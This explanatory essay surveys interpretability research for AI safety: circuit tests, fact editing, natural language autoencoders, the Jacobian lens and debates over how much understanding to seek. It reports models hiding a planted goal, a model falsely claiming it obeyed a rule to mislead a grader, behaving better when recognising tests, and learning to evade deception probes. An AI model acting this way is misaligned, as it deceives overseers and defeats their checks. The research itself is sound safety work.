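Here "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. Suppose the preference for the right verb is 5 in the whole model and 1 with every unit at its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, so the circuit is nearly sufficient. If everything except the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness score is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

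Circuits built from SAE features need a further control. As Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction also throws away whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose one component of an activation is 10, the SAE reconstructs it as 9, and the edit subtracts 3. Inserting the edited reconstruction gives 6, a drop of 4, and a quarter of that drop is reconstruction error. Adding only the intended change to the original activation gives 7:

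h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This isolates the edit, but the edited activation may still be one that the model never produces by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore also recommend making edits of the same size in other directions, taking replacement values from real inputs, and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour.

Researchers need interventions to distinguish features that look the same. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two "green" features that both activate when they ask a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. They found that the second feature is involved in hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when they asked for the hex value of green.

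They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the effective feature from ten groups of similar-looking ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. When it also saw the later features that each one connects to, it scored 0.381, which is still far from accurate enough to replace the experiment.

### How a successful test can mislead

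Removing a unit can have little effect even though the model normally uses it, because a backup takes over. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2023). Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", mostly through a few attention heads that copy the name. When the researchers disabled those heads, other heads that had contributed little began copying the name. A necessity test on the original heads alone would have suggested they hardly mattered.

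The opposite error occurs when an intervention changes the model's answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2024, discussed by Lamsiyah and colleagues) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction, which means replacing an activation's value along that direction with the value from another input.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, p and q. For inputs about cats p is 1, and for inputs about dogs it is −1, but no later part of the model reads p. Later parts do read q, and a negative value makes the model answer "dog", but q is 0 on all normal inputs. The model gets its usual answer from somewhere else. A researcher now patches the diagonal direction (1, 1), using a dog input to supply the new value:

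cat (1, 0), dog (−1, 0) → patched cat (0, −1)

The patch has turned the difference in p into a change in q, and the model answers "dog". One half of the direction is disconnected from the answer, and the other half is normally inactive. The patch therefore controls the model's answer, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that this direction is where the model stores the kind of animal when it runs without the patch.

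### Where a fact is stored

Fact editing, which Krakovna took as a sign that models store knowledge locally, is the clearest case of this problem. In 2022, Meng and colleagues damaged a GPT model's representation of the subject of a factual sentence, then restored individual activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, had a large effect. They then changed the weights of one MLP layer there and made the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, even in sentences not used for the edit.

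*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) measured where restoring activations helped most for each fact, then tried editing at different layers. The location was almost useless for predicting which layer would be best to edit, and edits could work well in layers where the fact did not appear to be. Both results can be right because restoring an activation shows that the information passes through it as the model produces its answer, while a successful edit shows that changing some weights is enough to produce a different answer. Makelov and colleagues connected such edits to their dormant routes, which would explain how an edit can work away from the place where the model normally recalls the fact.

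More recent work on neurons is also evidence against each fact being stored in a single place. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons in language models and found that they usually had to switch off many before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it through several paths. So a fact can be spread out and still be readable, but a researcher who finds one readable path should expect others.

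Editing a model to state a new fact does not necessarily make it believe that fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of how deeply a model holds an implanted belief. They found that mechanistic editing did not produce genuine beliefs, but that training on synthetic documents that presented the fact as true often did. Removing knowledge also seems difficult. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge without deleting it. Krakovna's example therefore still shows that a small edit can change a model's answers, but it is weak evidence that researchers have found where the knowledge is.

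### From one token to long behaviour

The Dallas graph explains how a model chose one token. A 2,000-token answer involves 2,000 such choices, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model may hide a vulnerability in a program through many individually ordinary choices, so an overseer would need to know how they combine. Even the explanation of a single choice can be too large to read, since large models need many neurons per token, as inneratom-ai found.

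Ladner and Althoff note that methods for finding circuits in the original network do not yet scale to frontier models, so researchers trace circuits through replacements. Another approach uses larger units of text. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* include work by Der, Kamath and Thompson on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which use activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. This gives researchers far fewer activations to examine, but it discards the order of the original activations, which researchers need to explain a circuit.

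## Using internal evidence to find and correct misalignment

Researchers may be able to tell that a model has the wrong goal from a few reliable internal signs, without a full explanation of the model. To test whether such signs are reliable, they need a model whose goal they already know.

### A model with a planted goal

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed a reward model (a network that grades answers during training) would score highly. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that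 it was doing so. It also acted on the five left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the hidden goal. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searched the training data and tried to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

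Access clearly helped, but the game could not show how much interpretability contributed, because the winning teams also had the training data. Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded with an SAE trained on the synthetic documents and failed with one trained on other text. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

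An auditor who has the original model can work without the documents. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

### When the model recognises a test

Auditors often test models in simulated scenarios, and a model that recognises one may behave better than it would in real use. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often said that a scenario looked like a test. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, researchers found directions in its activations that represented this recognition and suppressed them while the model ran.

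Misbehaviour became more common in some tests. But for seven of the nine directions the researchers tried, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved about as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, or less often. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. This conclusion needs some caution, because a direction for "this looks fake" may also help a model notice that someone is trying to trick it, so removing the direction could worsen its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

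### Removing a concept during training

Researchers who know which direction represents an unwanted concept can also try to stop a model from learning to use it. Casademunt and colleagues did this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). One of their cases was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

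They looked for candidate directions with SAEs and with principal component analysis, and chose the unwanted ones by examining the texts that activated them. During fine-tuning, they removed each chosen direction v, scaled to length 1, from the activation h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing the direction v from h leaves (0, 4). The model then has to fit the training examples without using that direction. The researchers stopped removing the direction when training ended. The model gave misaligned answers about a tenth as often and still learned its coding task.

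In CoinRun, the equivalent would be to remove the network's representation of the end of the level, leaving the coin as the best remaining guide to the reward. This wouldn't require moving the coin, but researchers would still need to suspect that the agent was heading for the end of the level. The method also fails if the network represents the concept along directions that the researchers missed.

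### Reading what a model has not said

Outer alignment depends on graders knowing what they are rewarding. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had not. A grader who trusted that line would have rewarded the model for breaking the rule. The model's written output never mentioned a grader, but a tool that describes its activations in English produced text about misleading a grader.

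That tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. Its two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an NLA as replacing an SAE's learned dictionary with ordinary English.

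Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. The score is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. Copies of the original model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training both parts on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

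The score does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could have developed a private code. The researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

The NLA's descriptions have already helped to find a fault in training. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model replied in Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such data when they looked for it.

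Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the NLA description of any token mentioned a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. These percentages are useful for comparisons, but they do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

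They then returned to the model with the planted goal. AI agents using an NLA could find the goal without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA had never trained on the documents about the Oxford study, but it started as a copy of the model and so inherited what the model had learned. The output of an NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. When agents could search the corpus containing the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

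### Does the text describe the activation?

NLAs hallucinate. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about its details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more often true. They could check these claims against the text, but they could not do the same for claims about what the model was thinking, which an overseer needs most. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts that someone is trying to monitor.

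A description that yields a good reconstruction may identify an activation without explaining it, as a library call number identifies a book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

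Another worry is that the verbalizer just reconstructs the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with twelve models, each trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The verbalizer's descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. For the same prompt, they contained different words for models with different secrets, so the words could not have come from the prompt alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a model's activations before and after this kind of training, and recovered the secret word for most models.

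These results show that NLAs can extract information that is missing from the text, but not that any particular sentence an NLA writes is true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later trained NLAs for factual accuracy as well as reconstruction to try to reduce unsupported claims.

For now, an NLA is most useful for suggesting what to test. In one audit, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

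### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, produces a list of words instead of a description. It leaves less room for an invented story but more for the reader to interpret. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it as

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

J is a grid of numbers that estimates how a small change in an activation affects the model's final vectors, at the same token and later ones. The researchers calculate J by averaging over 1,000 prompts. Norm rescales a final vector, and W_U then converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

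The average separates what an activation generally makes a model likely to say from its effect in one context. If a change in the activation raises the score for "fake" by 0.6 in one prompt and 0.8 in another, the average is 0.7, so the lens associates that change with "fake". Effects of 0.8 and −0.8 would average to zero, and the lens would not make that association.

The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in the model with the planted goal, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests it also showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes exposed harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This supports the Sonnet 4.5 result using a different method for finding the directions, though the same doubt about side effects applies.

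The lens works one token at a time, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to name, and its output in roughly the first third of a model is mostly noise. An October version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate grid for each group and learns to give little weight to the noisy ones. Anthropic reports this version is better at finding the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. In one of the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Nanda has replicated some of the original findings on an open-weight model.

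### Training on an internal signal

Useful signals in a model's activations can serve as rewards in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad et al., Goodfire, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 12B to detect claims that the model had probably invented, then used the probes' scores as the reward for teaching it to correct or withdraw them. This is much cheaper than checking every claim against outside sources. The full system, which also used the probes while the trained model was answering, made the model 58% less likely to hallucinate and preserved its scores on standard benchmarks.

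A model trained on a detector's output may learn to defeat the detector, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues had warned. Goodfire ran its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the answers of the model being trained. That model therefore could not earn reward by rearranging its own activations, but it could still learn to phrase false claims in ways that the frozen copy misread.

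Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured both kinds of evasion in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They trained models on coding tasks that the models could cheat on by hard-coding the expected answers, and penalised them when a probe detected deception. With or without the penalty, the models' activations drifted away from what the probe had learned to recognise. The penalty encouraged the models to change their text, typically by adding a justification for the cheating that got it past the probe. A large enough penalty, combined with a strong constraint on how far the model could move from its starting point, could produce honest models.

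So the risk is real, but the objection is too strong as a general rule. The result also may not hold for a more capable model, which might find evasions that these models did not. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* recommends the milder option of using the signal to choose between training methods without training on it directly. This should slow models from learning to hide things, though it may not prevent it.

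Anthropic researchers using the Jacobian lens found a less direct way to change a model's internal reasoning. They trained a model on what it should say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. The lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity", and removing those representations undid most of the improvement. The internal evidence helped explain why the training worked, but the training did not use a detector's output as a reward.

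### How much understanding to aim for

All these tools can be useful without anyone understanding the whole model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete understanding and made such uses its main aim. The team wants to work directly on safety problems and measure progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can do on current models and which resemble the problem they eventually need to solve. One example is recovering a secret word from a model that will not say it. The team would try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only when those fail. It had already seen ordinary probes beat its SAEs at detecting harmful prompts.

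Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim of complete understanding a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would reveal several wrong assumptions at once. His main concern is that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

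Gao's evidence is a method for training small models with very few connections. An earlier circuit in GPT-2 used over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team can explain behaviours of similar complexity in its sparse models with about six channels and neurons. This is a large improvement, but the team built these models to be easy to understand, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing ones. He also admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, which he takes to mean that there is progress left to measure.

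A commenter on Gao's post replied that complete understanding is impossible, because a model inherits more of the world's detail than any person can keep in mind. Even to answer a single question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Backup attention heads also make this hard in practice. The commenter asked how Gao's aim would differ from the pragmatic one if he would settle for more reliable explanations.

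Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think that complex systems such as brains, weather and large neural networks do not generally reduce to a few mechanisms that a person could follow. Compressing a model large enough to be useful into such an explanation would, they argue, lose too much. They point to years of disappointing results, and prefer to study and control representations spread across many neurons without first explaining the parts. They therefore don't object to looking inside models, and steering and concept ablation fit their view fairly well.

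Anthropic, which did much to establish the ambitious programme, moved closer to DeepMind's position in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Jack Lindsey writes that his team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more attention to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to basic research on how models think and generalize.

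Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Complete understanding may still be possible, but these developments make waiting for it riskier.

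The pragmatic view would gain most from internal tools that keep working on new models and repeatedly catch real misbehaviour that simple probes and checks of the model's written reasoning miss. If those tools failed on a new kind of model, that would support Gao, especially if someone who understood the mechanism had predicted the failure. Gao also needs his small circuits to carry over to models not designed to be readable. Hendrycks and Hiscott would look right if more detailed circuits stopped improving predictions of a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, while coarser measurements of its representations predicted that behaviour just as well.
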